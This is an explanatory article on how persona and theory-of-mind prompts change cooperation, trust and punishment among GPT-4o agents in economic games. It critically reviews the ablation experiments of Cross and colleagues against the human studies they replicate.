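# How personas and theory-of-mind prompts change cooperation, reciprocity and punishment among language-model agents

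## The games, the prompts and how an ablation works

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to decide what a simulated person or automated assistant does next. The program sends the model a text called a prompt, which describes a situation and ends with a question, and treats the model's reply as the agent's action. Since about 2023, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have had these agents play economic games, which are short tasks with money or points at stake. Experimenters had long used such games to measure how much people cooperate, reciprocate and punish.

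How an agent plays depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and much of this research consists of changing the wording. A persona prompt tells the agent who it is, in one line ("You are selfish") or in as much detail as a life story with a job and a list of traits. A theory-of-mind prompt tells the agent to work out what the other players believe, want or will do before it acts. (In psychology, "theory of mind" is the human capacity to attribute mental states to others.) Other prompts mention the agent's feelings, its best strategy, or what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Some researchers want agents that can stand in for human subjects, while others want agents that cooperate, and a prompt that serves one aim can easily work against the other.

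### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A player who defects earns 7 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. Defecting therefore always earns a player 2 more, but two players who both defect earn 6 in total, compared with 10 if both cooperate.

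The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) gave each of four GPT-4o agents 10 points and let them put any number into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Each contributed point therefore becomes 2 points, of which the giver gets back 0.5. If all four give everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps everything while the others give everything, each player receives 15 from the pot and the free-rider ends with 25. With $N$ players and a multiplier of $m$, each contributed point returns $m/N$ to its giver. The dilemma exists as long as $m$ lies between 1 and $N$, because giving then increases the group's total but leaves the giver with less. Cooperation in this game is the amount contributed.

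Players of the trust game move in turn. A sender with, say, 10 dollars passes some of it on, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes on $g$ and gets back $r$, the sender ends with $10 - g + r$ and a receiver who started with nothing ends with $3g - r$. For example, if the sender passes on 6 dollars, the receiver gets 18. Returning 9 leaves the sender with 13 and the receiver with 9, while returning nothing leaves the sender with 4 and the receiver with 18. The sender profits only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum. Experimenters use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

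In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects. If the proposer offers 2 dollars out of 10 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets 8 and the responder gets 2. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but human responders usually turn down offers below 30 per cent of the sum. Student proposers offer around 40 per cent.

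A responder who rejects this offer gives up 2 dollars to punish the proposer, who loses 8. *The effect of altruistic tendency on fairness in third-party punishment* classes this as second-party punishment, because the victim of the unfairness pays for it. In third-party punishment, an observer who lost nothing pays instead. Cross and colleagues let an agent that had watched a player keep a whole endowment spend 2 dollars to cut that player's earnings by 6.

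Reciprocity means responding in kind to another player's earlier move. As Thielmann and colleagues point out, it becomes possible when players meet repeatedly or when one moves after another. An agent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move, is reciprocating, whereas one that cooperates in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no earlier move to respond to. Returning money in the trust game may or may not be reciprocity, since a receiver who would share with anyone also returns money. *When Punishment Pays* points out that in groups, a player who responds to a free-rider by withholding a contribution also hurts everyone who did contribute. Punishment can target the free-rider alone, but it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each player has a reason to leave it to the others.

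Choices in these games rarely reveal the reasons behind them. A sender who keeps all 10 dollars may be greedy, or may only expect the receiver to be greedy. Roughly, a persona changes what the agent wants, and a theory-of-mind instruction changes what it expects. In the trust game, expectations matter even to a selfish sender. In the simplified version that Thielmann and colleagues analyse, a sender who trusts earns 6 if the receiver shares and 0 if not, while a sender who keeps the money earns 3. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does better by defecting whether it expects the other player to cooperate or defect, so a more accurate prediction gives it no reason to cooperate. A prediction can affect the choice only if the game is repeated or the player has some concern for the other player.

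### The levers

Cross and colleagues printed the wording of their prompts. Their persona text fills a template with a name, age, gender, occupation, background and traits. One character, Grace Okonjo, is a 36-year-old non-profit director, "Altruistic, optimistic about human nature, believes in karma". Another, James Miller, is a 52-year-old executive "focused solely on personal gain". The agent must then describe its approach to trust and fairness versus maximising its own payoff, and its answer is added to the context for the decision. In the trust experiment, the template also states the character's "cooperation tendency", so if Grace sends more money than James, the model has followed a description that nearly stated the result. A persona's effect is more informative when it changes behaviour that the text never mentions, or keeps an agent consistent across two different tasks.

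The theory-of-mind instruction in the same experiment tells the agent to consider the other player's past actions and traits, and ends with the question "What kind of person are they and how might they respond?" The agent is prompted both to infer what the partner is thinking and to look at the record of what the partner did. If agents treat partners differently after this instruction, a plain reminder to look at the record might have had the same effect. For the public goods game, Cross and colleagues added another question, about how the group would react to the agent's own decision, which is closer to forecasting consequences than to reading character. A good answer to these questions also doesn't guarantee a matching action. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), separates the ability to predict another player from the ability to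 act on the prediction, and gives the example of a model that predicts "rock" and plays scissors.

An emotion question is shorter. The agent has to "reflect on how you're feeling emotionally about the current situation", and its reply is added to the context. The agent then makes its decision with a sentence about anger or gratitude in its context, which is what matters for the experiment, whether or not the model feels anything.

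Prompts labelled as strategy questions differ between experiments. In the trust experiment, the prompt is "What's the best strategy for reward in the game", which doesn't specify whose reward or over what period. The public goods prompt is a paragraph long and includes the sentence "Focus on selfishly maximizing your own earnings". This gives the agent a goal as well as a topic to think about, so any effect of "strategic reflection" in that game comes partly from the instruction to be selfish.

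### Agents made of components

Many of the experiments use Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind that keeps these questions separate, so that a researcher can remove one and leave the rest alone. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, based its design on an idea from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? In Concordia, each question of this sort can be a component. The program sends it to the model separately, together with relevant memories, and stores the answer as text.

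Cross and colleagues write the procedure as two sampling steps. First each component $i$ produces its text:

$$z_i^{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^i(\{z_j^t : j \in \mathrm{dep}(i)\},\ m_t)\big)$$

Then the agent acts:

$$a_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^a(\{z_j^t : j \in \mathrm{dep}(\mathrm{action})\})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the language model, $m_t$ is the agent's memory of everything it has observed up to time $t$, and $z_j^t$ is the current text of component $j$. The set $\mathrm{dep}(i)$ lists the components whose answers are given to component $i$, and $\mathrm{dep}(\mathrm{action})$ lists those used for the decision. The functions $f^i$ and $f^a$ only join these texts into one prompt. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The model assigns probabilities to possible replies and the program samples one, so the same agent can act differently on a second run.

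For example, a sender might have 10 dollars and a partner who earlier paid to punish a selfish player. The sender's memory includes this punishment. One component summarises what the agent has observed, and another describes its current situation. The persona component describes how the character thinks about fairness, and the theory-of-mind component gives a view of the partner. The program combines these outputs and adds the decision prompt, which tells the model to think step by step about what the character will do. The model then writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and states how much to send.

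Another part of Concordia, the Game Master, manages the world outside the agents and is named after the storyteller in games like Dungeons and Dragons. It keeps the accounts, can stop an agent from paying money it does not have, and passes each player the appropriate observations. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses it to stage laboratory experiments scene by scene with Google's Gemma 2 model, so that agents may describe their intentions freely while the procedure stays fixed. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's second version, in which any number of context components feed exactly one acting component. If an agent keeps failing at a negotiation, a researcher can replace its planning component or add one for social reasoning and see whether the failure goes away.

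The equations imply that a component influences the action only through the words it adds to the context. The same model writes those words and makes the decision. A component called "emotion" or "theory of mind" is therefore a question and the model's answer to it, and calling it a cognitive mechanism is an interpretation that needs experimental evidence.

### What an ablation can show

An ablation removes or adds one component at a time and compares the agents' behaviour with and without it. Cross and colleagues start with a base agent that has the memory, the situation summary and the decision prompt. This agent already reasons step by step before it answers, so the comparison measures what a further question adds to that reasoning.

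An ablation can test components in a full crossing or add them in sequence. With a persona (P) and a theory-of-mind instruction (T), a full crossing tests four agents: neither, P alone, T alone, and both. A sequence that adds P first tests three: neither, P alone, and both. The sequence needs fewer agents, and the difference grows quickly with the number of components. With four components, a full crossing needs 16 agents and a sequence needs only five. However, this sequence never tests T alone. If an effect appears only at the last step, we can conclude that T helps an agent that already has a persona, but not whether T would have produced the effect alone, making the persona unnecessary, or whether the effect requires both. The order in which components are added also determines which one the effect is attributed to.

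Cross and colleagues followed the advice of Vezhnevets and colleagues to make as few modelling choices as possible, adding a component only when the simpler agent failed to reproduce the human pattern. They call both the persona and the theory-of-mind questions essential, but their tabulated results include no agent given the questions without a persona.

An ablation can show that a component helped in a particular setup, but not that it is necessary. To show that it helped, a researcher needs only a difference between agents with and without the component, using one model and one set of wordings. If the component were necessary, no agent without it would show the effect, and an ablation never tests all of those agents. A reworded decision prompt might produce the same effect. So might another model, particularly a reasoning model, which developers train to produce long internal reasoning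 and which may consider the other player without being prompted. The component might also help simply because it lengthens the prompt and gives the model another occasion to deliberate, whatever the question is about. The obvious control is a component of similar length on an irrelevant subject.

The wording of a prompt may also affect the results. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend sampling from many phrasings of each question to check that irrelevant details do not change the outcome. An ablation with only one phrasing per component cannot separate the effect of a question's content from the effect of its wording.

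### Human fit and cooperation

Human fit is how closely agents reproduce what human subjects do in the same game, and cooperation is how much agents send, share or contribute. More cooperation can mean a worse human fit. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, a review by Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent in a meta-analysis of human players. A kinder persona would have widened that gap, and a moderately selfish one might have closed it. Similarly, in the gossip study by Cross and colleagues, the component that most improved human fit was the one that included the instruction to be selfish.

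The comparison also depends on the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. A prompt that corrects excessive cooperation in one model may therefore be unnecessary in another.

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who designed Concordia, distinguish in their 2025 account between users who want a faithful model of social life and users who want to rank AI systems by performance. They argue that no single scenario serves both equally well. The test for cooperative agents is fairly direct, because a researcher can check whether cooperation rose and whether it held up against partners who exploit it. To test human fit, a researcher must first decide what has to match, such as the average amount, the direction of a difference between two conditions,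 the spread between individuals or the trend over rounds. Cross and colleagues count an effect as validated if it runs in the human direction and reaches statistical significance. This rule is lenient because an effect half the human size can pass, and agents don't have to vary as much as people do.

A model's familiarity with a game can also make its match with human behaviour misleading. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) hold that simply asking a model to play the prisoner's dilemma is not a valid test, because the model was trained on countless papers about it. Disguising the game in a new story with the same incentives may help. A related problem arises when researchers try different architectures until one reproduces a published finding. They have then used the human data to choose the agent, so the match is partly a product of the search. Vezhnevets and colleagues rank as the best evidence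 a correct prediction about people whose behaviour could not have shaped either the model or the agent's design.

Three statistics recur in these comparisons. A regression coefficient is the change in the outcome when a factor changes by one unit. For example, Cross and colleagues found a coefficient of 9 for "the partner punished" in their trust experiment, meaning that senders gave partners who had punished 9 percentage points more of their money. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. Eta squared is the share of the variation in the outcome, from 0 to 1, that is associated with the difference between conditions.

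P-values from simulated experiments are easy to over-interpret because researchers can add runs with little effort, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The runs also use one model and a limited set of personas, so 400 runs provide less information about human variety than 400 people would.

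## Third-party punishment and trust: adding one prompt component at a time

A bystander who pays to punish a selfish stranger gets nothing back directly. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, proposed that the bystander may recover the cost later because people who see the punishment conclude that the punisher is trustworthy, and they tested this on human subjects. Cross and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o agents, starting with the base agent, then adding personas, and then a theory-of-mind question. They concluded that both additions are essential. Their results support a weaker claim, mainly because of how they worded the prompts and which agents they left out.

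### The human experiment

In Jordan and colleagues' theory, signallers may punish, and choosers decide whether to take a signaller as a partner. Trustworthy signallers do best by cooperating when someone trusts them, while exploitative signallers do best by defecting. Choosers can't tell which kind they face. The loss from punishing can be small or large, and the key assumption is that it is small more often for trustworthy signallers. Jordan and colleagues argue that whatever rewards honesty, such as victims who return favours or institutions that reward cooperation, also rewards people who deter harm to others.

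Suppose that half of all signallers are trustworthy, and that a chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to an exploitative one. The chooser then loses 0.5 on average by accepting a random signaller. Suppose also that 40 per cent of trustworthy signallers and 10 per cent of exploitative ones lose little by punishing, and that these are the signallers who punish. Then 80 per cent of punishers are trustworthy, and the chooser gains 0.4 on average by accepting one. Only 40 per cent of non-punishers are trustworthy, and the chooser loses 0.8 on average by accepting one.

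More generally, let $p_T$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities that punishing is cheap for a trustworthy and an exploitative signaller. Let $b$ be the share of trustworthy signallers times the chooser's gain from one, and $c$ the share of exploitative signallers times the loss. Choosers do best by accepting punishers and rejecting everyone else if

$$\frac{p_T}{p_E} > \frac{c}{b} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1-p_E}{1-p_T} > \frac{b}{c}.$$

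In the example, the left-hand sides are 4 and 1.5, and the right-hand sides are 2 and 0.5. If both conditions hold, a signaller gains by punishing whenever the cost is lower than the benefit of finding a partner.

Jordan and colleagues ran their experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first stage, a helper could share money with a recipient, and a signaller could pay to punish a helper who refused. In the second stage, the signaller was the receiver in a trust game, and a new player, the chooser, was the sender. Of 397 signallers, 41 per cent punished. Choosers trusted punishers more, sending them 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. Punishers were also more trustworthy on average, returning 8 percentage points more of what they received than non-punishers did.

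The effect shrank when signallers could also share money. Only 30 per cent then punished, the extra trust in punishers fell to 4 points, and punishers no longer returned more than others. Jordan and colleagues had predicted this, because helping someone is better evidence of trustworthiness than punishing someone. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) found a similar preference in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*. When bystanders chose between two people who had spent different amounts on helping a victim, they picked the bigger spender 63 times out of 65. When the money had gone on punishing, they picked the bigger spender 36 times out of 56. Subjects in *Why we don't always punish* were more willing to play a trust game with third parties who had punished than with victims who had punished.

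### The base agent always punishes

In the agent version, a programmed helper with 10 dollars always keeps all of it. One agent, the signaller, watches and may pay 2 dollars to cut the helper's winnings by 6. A second agent, the chooser, then plays the trust game with the signaller, knowing whether the signaller punished the helper. Cross and colleagues describe the first stage as a trust game too, so the helper might have kept the money out of distrust. In the human experiment, the helper could only share or refuse, which makes a refusal easier to interpret as selfishness.

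The base agent punished in 100 per cent of runs, even at a sampling temperature of 1.0. At that setting, the program draws each word with the probability that the model assigns to it, whereas near 0 it almost always takes the most probable word. GPT-4o must therefore have assigned almost no probability to not punishing this helper, and more runs of the same agent would not have produced the mixture of punishers and non-punishers found among humans.

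Personas did produce a mixture. According to the conference version of their paper, Cross and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 write 40 characters with different jobs, backgrounds and traits. Besides the altruistic charity director and the ruthless executive, these include Mei Lin, a game theory researcher, and Leo Virtanen, a mediator who "seeks win-win solutions". When the agents had both personas and the theory-of-mind question, 64.8 per cent of signallers punished if they knew that the chooser would find out, still well above the human rate of 41 per cent. The rate presumably depends on the characters, and a set with more ruthless executives might have come closer to the human rate.

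The table compares the human results with those of the agents. Amounts are average percentages of the money available, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| | Humans | Personas only | Personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 (37.4) | 48.5 (17.1) | 50.0 (12.8) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 (38.2) | 48.0 (18.8) | 41.0 (15.7) |
| **Difference in trust** | **16.46** | **0.49** | **9.00** |
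| Returned by punishers | 45.3 (22.5) | 59.0 (12.2) | 55.0 (8.9) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 (26.0) | 48.9 (13.0) | 45.0 (10.8) |
| **Difference in returns** | **8.41** | **10.07** | **10.09** |

### Personas and returns

Agents that had punished returned about 10 percentage points more than agents that had not, with or without the theory-of-mind question. Cross and colleagues conclude that personas are enough to make an agent behave consistently across the two tasks. The sample descriptions never mention punishment, so GPT-4o had to work out from a character's general outlook whether to pay to penalise a stranger, and then how much money to return to someone else.

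However, the prompt encourages this connection. The persona text states each character's "cooperation tendency", but Cross and colleagues omit it from their four printed sample characters, so readers can't tell how strongly it influenced the agents. The agent also describes its own approach to fairness before it decides, and an agent that has just called itself fair will probably both punish unfairness and return money. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies of simulated societies, uses the term "lead-the-witness" for prompts that tell agents to show the bias under study. The cooperation tendency is a milder case because the agent must still work out what a cooperative character would do.

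The persona question also tells the agent to consider "your past actions". By the second stage, a signaller's memory should include its own decision to punish or not. A signaller that punished may return more money because its character is fair, or because the model continues the pattern of acting against selfishness that it finds in memory. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have the program choose at random whether the agent punishes and record the choice in the agent's memory. If agents assigned to punish also returned more than those assigned not to, the record would explain part of the effect that Cross and colleagues attribute to stable traits.

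The small number of characters also limits this result. If the program draws the 40 characters evenly, each one is the signaller in about ten of the 400 runs. A test that treats all 400 runs as independent therefore overstates how certain we can be that another set of characters would show the same link.

### The theory-of-mind question and trust

With personas only, choosers sent punishers and non-punishers nearly the same amount. Cross and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that they defaulted to one level of trust whatever the partner had done. The theory-of-mind question raised the difference from 0.49 to 9.00 percentage points, a little over half the human 16.46. (The paper's statement that punishers received 22 per cent more describes the same difference in relative terms.)

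Most of this change came from lower trust in non-punishers. Choosers cut the share they sent to non-punishers from 48.0 to 41.0 per cent and raised the share they sent to punishers from 48.5 to 50.0 per cent. Signallers with the theory-of-mind question also returned about 4 points less, whether or not they had punished. The agents that fit human behaviour better, by Cross and colleagues' criterion, were therefore slightly less trusting and less generous.

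Choosers gave up earnings on average by trusting non-punishing agents less. Those agents returned 45 per cent of the tripled amount, or about 1.35 dollars on average for each dollar sent, compared with about 1.65 dollars from punishers. If these shares did not depend on how much the chooser sent, a chooser who cared only about average earnings should have sent everything to either type. The choosers were right that punishers would return more, but they underestimated how much non-punishers would return. Human choosers had better reason to be careful, because human non-punishers returned only about 1.11 dollars per dollar sent, and their returns varied much more.

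The change may not have come from reasoning about the partner's mind, because the question also points the chooser to the partner's past actions. The only relevant action here was the decision to punish or not. According to the conference version, the program also inserts the summary of the agent's observations into this prompt, so the chooser sees the record again just before answering. Cross and colleagues say that the personas-only agents lacked explicit prompting to consider their partner's past behaviour. Researchers could test whether a reminder would have been enough by comparing the full question with a single line stating what the partner did, and with a question about the partner's character that leaves out past actions.

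The human choosers also had a kind of reminder, because Jordan and colleagues used the strategy method, in which subjects state in advance what they would do in each possible case. Each chooser gave one amount for a partner who had punished and another for a partner who had not, which makes the difference hard to overlook. Each agent chooser met only one partner. An agent with a persona and no theory-of-mind question might have distinguished the two cases if it had faced both. People may not need this contrast, though. Batistoni and colleagues told bystanders what third parties had spent on punishing or helping, and the bystanders entrusted more money to those who had spent more.

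Cross and colleagues left out an agent with the theory-of-mind question and no persona, but they could have used one to study trust. Such an agent might always punish, which would leave no non-punishers whose returns could be compared. But the experimenters could have programmed some signallers not to punish, just as they programmed the helper to be selfish, so that choosers without personas met both kinds of partner. If these choosers had trusted punishers more, personas would have been unnecessary for this finding.

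Cross and colleagues ran the agent with both components 400 times and the personas-only agent 100 times, so the estimate for the personas-only agent is much less precise. Its standard error of 3.80 gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −7 to 8 percentage points, which includes fairly large effects but excludes one of 9 points. A better test compares the two coefficients directly. They differ by 8.5 points with a standard error of about 4.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is much weaker evidence than the $p < 0.001$ that Cross and colleagues report for the coefficient of the agent with both components.

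However, the small sample probably doesn't explain the null result. Cross and colleagues also ran 100 trials each of two agents that had the persona and the theory-of-mind question. One also had a question about strategy, and the other had one about emotion. The differences in trust were 8.35 and 10.22 points, both statistically significant. So the theory-of-mind wording had a similar effect in three configurations, although all three used GPT-4o, the same wording and presumably the same cast.

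For the personas-only agent, some test statistics in the text don't match the table. The text gives $t = -0.566$ for the difference in trust and $t = 6.95$ for the difference in returns, while the table gives 0.13 and 3.82. The table's figures agree with its means and standard errors, and the figures in the text may come from a different batch of runs. The conclusions are the same either way, because both sets show a clear difference in returns but not in trust, though the evidence on returns is weaker if the table is right.

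### How much the agents varied

Agents varied much less than people did. The standard deviation of the amount sent was about 38 percentage points among human choosers and 13 to 16 among agents with both components. For returns, it was 22 to 26 points among people and 9 to 11 among agents. Many people send nothing or everything, while most of these agents must have stayed fairly near the middle.

The comparison with humans therefore depends on the units. In percentage points, the agents' difference in trust is about half the human one. Divided by the typical standard deviation, it is larger, at about 0.63 for agents and 0.44 for humans. For returns, the figures are 1.02 for agents and 0.35 for humans, so by this measure punishment is about three times as informative about an agent as about a person. Agents were less likely than people to punish and then return little, or to decline to punish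 and then return a lot, which would make sense if the same short character description guides both decisions.

When agents vary little, a difference also reaches statistical significance more easily, and Cross and colleagues require significance for a replication. If agents had varied as much as people and about 65 per cent had punished, a 9-point difference would have needed roughly 300 runs to reach significance, so 100 would have been too few.

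### Punishing in private

Cross and colleagues then used the agent with both components to make a prediction. In the private condition, they told signallers that the chooser would not learn of their decision, and the share who punished fell from 64.8 per cent to 48.9 per cent. Cross and colleagues attribute the drop of about 16 points to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness.

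Experiments on people make this subtraction doubtful. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) let subjects pay 5 cents to remove 15 from a selfish player, the same ratio as 2 dollars to 6. No later partner would learn what they had done. Subjects punished 32 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent when they also had a chance to share money themselves. The chance to share would have made punishment less useful as a signal if anyone had been watching, but it changed neither the price of punishing nor the other player's selfishness. Jordan and Rand conclude that people tend to act as if their reputation were at stake, even when it isn't. If so, some private punishment also comes from concern for reputation, and the difference between public and private rates understates the role of that concern.

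Another possible explanation is that people who decline to share feel hypocritical about punishing someone else for the same thing. Jordan and Rand tested this by measuring about two weeks later which subjects were inclined to share. If hypocrisy were the cause, the chance to share should have reduced punishment more among non-sharers than among sharers, but the difference wasn't significant. The reduction among sharers alone wasn't significant either, so the evidence on punishment is still somewhat ambiguous.

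The agents' private punishment has a simpler possible explanation. GPT-4o without a persona punished every time, so punishing was its default response to this scenario. Personas gave some characters a reason not to punish, and being told that nobody would know gave some of them another. The 48.9 per cent rate of punishment in private may be what remained of that default. Running GPT-4o without a persona in both conditions would help test this. If it also punished every time in private, there would be little reason to attribute the remaining punishment to the characters' moral motives.

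The predicted direction does match human behaviour. Batistoni and colleagues found that third parties spent about 5 cents more, out of a possible 45, when a future partner would learn of it, and that partner choice increased spending on punishment less than spending on help. The two studies by Jordan and her co-authors also suggest a drop of about 9 percentage points among people, from 41 per cent with reputation at stake to 32 per cent without, although the studies used different samples. But Batistoni and colleagues published in January 2022, so their result may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which makes the match weaker evidence.

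### Whether both components are essential

Like any ablation, this one can't show that the two components are the only way to reproduce the human findings. A mixture of language models or a single line such as "You are selfish" might also have produced some non-punishers.

GPT-4o's punishment decisions varied only when these prompts described different characters. With those descriptions, agents that punished also returned more, even without a theory-of-mind question. Adding that question to the character descriptions made choosers favour punishers in three configurations. It is still unclear whether the question did this by making the model infer something about the partner's mind.

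In the conference version, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-designed prompts are "degrees of freedom" that may limit how far the results generalise. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that small changes to the agents' architecture altered the results of prisoner's dilemma and social-network echo chamber simulations with four language models. It argues that stronger claims require checks across more design choices. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds that the checks should also depend on how open-ended the simulation is and what is at stake in using it. The trust experiment is a tightly controlled game, so it has a manageable number of design choices to vary. But "essential" is a strong claim, and Cross and colleagues tested it with only one model and one wording of each question.

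A chooser could send more to punishers simply because the model approves of punishing selfish people, without inferring anything about the punisher. Two results from the human experiment provide a stricter test of the theory-of-mind component. Human choosers largely stopped favouring punishers when they could also see whether the signaller had helped someone. The advantage of punishers also fell, from 16 points to 3, when Jordan and colleagues replaced the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which what matters about a partner is whether they would reject a low offer. If agents given the theory-of-mind question showed both declines, and agents given only a reminder of the record did not, there would be much better reason to think that the question leads GPT-4o to consider what kind of person the partner is.

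## Gossip and exclusion in a public goods game

In the second half of their study, Cross and colleagues moved from pairs to groups of four agents playing a public goods game. The agents could gossip about each other and, in one version, vote to exclude someone. The agent from the trust experiment, which has a persona and a theory-of-mind question, matched three of six human effects. Adding a question about strategy raised the number to five, and Cross and colleagues concluded that strategic reasoning is the critical component. But by their own rule for counting a match, an agent with neither a persona nor a theory-of-mind question also matches three effects, and the strategy question contains an instruction to be selfish.

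### The human experiment

In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) studied 216 people in nine laboratory sessions of 24. Everyone played three versions of the game for six rounds each, in an order that varied between sessions. Groups changed after every round, and no two people met twice within a version. As in the agent version, each player received 10 points per round and an equal share of a doubled pot.

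The basic version had no further rules. In the gossip version, players saw what everyone had contributed and could then send a note about one group member to that person's next group. In the third version, players could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes. Anyone who received two or more votes sat out the round and earned nothing.

When a group excluded someone, the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 instead of 2. Each point therefore still returned 0.5 to its giver, because 1.5/3 equals 2/4. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$, that player earns

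$$10 - c_i + 0.5\sum_j c_j$$

in a group of three or four. Excluding someone who would have contributed 4 points costs each remaining player 2 points, and excluding a complete free-rider costs them nothing but also gains them nothing. A vote to exclude can therefore benefit the voters only by changing how people behave later. The excluded player can lose much more, up to the 25 points that a lone free-rider earns.

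People contributed an average of 17.54 points out of 60 in the basic version, 29.79 with gossip, and 42.89 with gossip and ostracism. The last figure counts excluded players, who could not contribute, as contributing zero. Part of the increase came from the threat alone, since in the first round, before anyone had written a note, people gave an average of 4.91 points in the basic version, 6.01 with gossip, and 6.80 with gossip and ostracism. After that, contributions fell in the basic and gossip versions but rose in the version with ostracism.

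Players used more than 80 per cent of their chances to gossip, and they wrote mostly about players who had given less than their group's average. The worse the notes about a player were, the more likely the next group was to exclude that player. Players who returned from exclusion gave 2.86 points more than before, while others gave 0.26 more over the same rounds. Excluded players had usually given little at the start and so had more room to rise, which may explain some of this gap. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because smaller groups produce less, but by the fifth round players earned the most in the version that allowed exclusion.

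Gossip alone didn't stop contributions from declining. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a note about a low contributor also makes its readers afraid of being exploited. Without a vote to exclude that player, readers can act on their fear only by contributing less, which hurts the whole group.

### Five agent designs

Cross and colleagues ran five sessions of 24 GPT-4o agents for each design. Three of their six target effects are differences between versions of the game: contributions are higher with gossip than in the basic version, and higher with ostracism than in either of the other two. The other three are trends over the rounds: contributions fall in the basic version and with gossip, and rise with ostracism. The table gives average total contributions, with standard deviations in parentheses. The fourth column gives the average distance from the three human means. The last column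 gives the number of effects matched, meaning that they run in the human direction and are statistically significant.

| | Basic | Gossip | Gossip with ostracism | Distance from humans | Effects matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17.54 (16.28) | 29.79 (16.54) | 42.89 (14.79) | | |
| Neither persona nor theory of mind | 24.51 (9.30) | 31.87 (6.72) | 32.37 (6.31) | 6.5 | 3 |
| Persona only | 29.63 (17.64) | 32.73 (16.12) | 33.25 (11.35) | 8.2 | 2 |
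| Persona and theory of mind | 27.35 (12.40) | 35.54 (10.15) | 36.68 (8.22) | 7.3 | 3 |
| The same plus emotion | 29.13 (10.52) | 36.76 (8.32) | 34.62 (8.05) | 8.9 | 3 |
| The same plus strategy | 12.54 (6.45) | 30.39 (4.33) | 35.76 (6.64) | 4.2 | 5 |

The agent with a persona and a theory-of-mind question contributed more when others could gossip, but the option to exclude someone added almost nothing. Its contributions didn't decline in the basic version and rose in the other two.

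The emotion question didn't help. Agents with it gave more under gossip alone than under gossip and ostracism, the reverse of the human result. Their contributions also rose over the rounds in all three versions. Agents with both the emotion and strategy questions behaved much like those with only the strategy question.

The trend results for agents and humans are less comparable than they look. Cross and colleagues say they applied the same statistical tests to both, but their reported degrees of freedom imply that they fitted a line through six round averages for the agents, whereas Feinberg and colleagues tested how 216 individuals changed. With only six points, a small, steady rise can be statistically significant, while a larger, uneven one may not be. For instance, the strategy agents' upward trend under ostracism is a rise of about one point over the whole game.

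### How the strategy question improved the fit

The strategy question brought the agents' behaviour closer to that of humans, mainly by making the agents less cooperative. It lowered contributions by 14.8 points in the basic version, 5.2 points with gossip and 0.9 points with ostracism. Across the three versions, agents gave 21 per cent less with the question than without it.

The gap between gossip and ostracism also grew, from 1.1 points to 5.4, because contributions fell more with gossip than with ostracism. The human gap was 13.1 points, and people reached it by giving more under ostracism than any of the agents did. Cross and colleagues say the strategy component is necessary to reproduce the "additional boost" from ostracism. For GPT-4o, it would be more accurate to say that the question reduced contributions less when agents could vote someone out.

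In the basic version, the strategy agents' contributions fell by about 0.54 points per round. Given their average, the fitted line runs from about 3.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the sixth. People's contributions also fell, but they started higher, at 4.91 points, and contributed more on average.

Strategy agents also differed from one another much less than people did, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points compared with 15 to 17. The agent with only a persona had the most human-like spread, even though it matched the fewest effects. The strategy agent could therefore be a poor choice for simulating groups that mix generous people and free-riders. As in the trust experiment, low variation also inflates standardised effect sizes. The difference between the basic and ostracism versions has an eta squared of 0.89 for strategy agents and 0.66 for people, although the difference in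 points is slightly smaller for the agents.

### What the strategy question tells the agent

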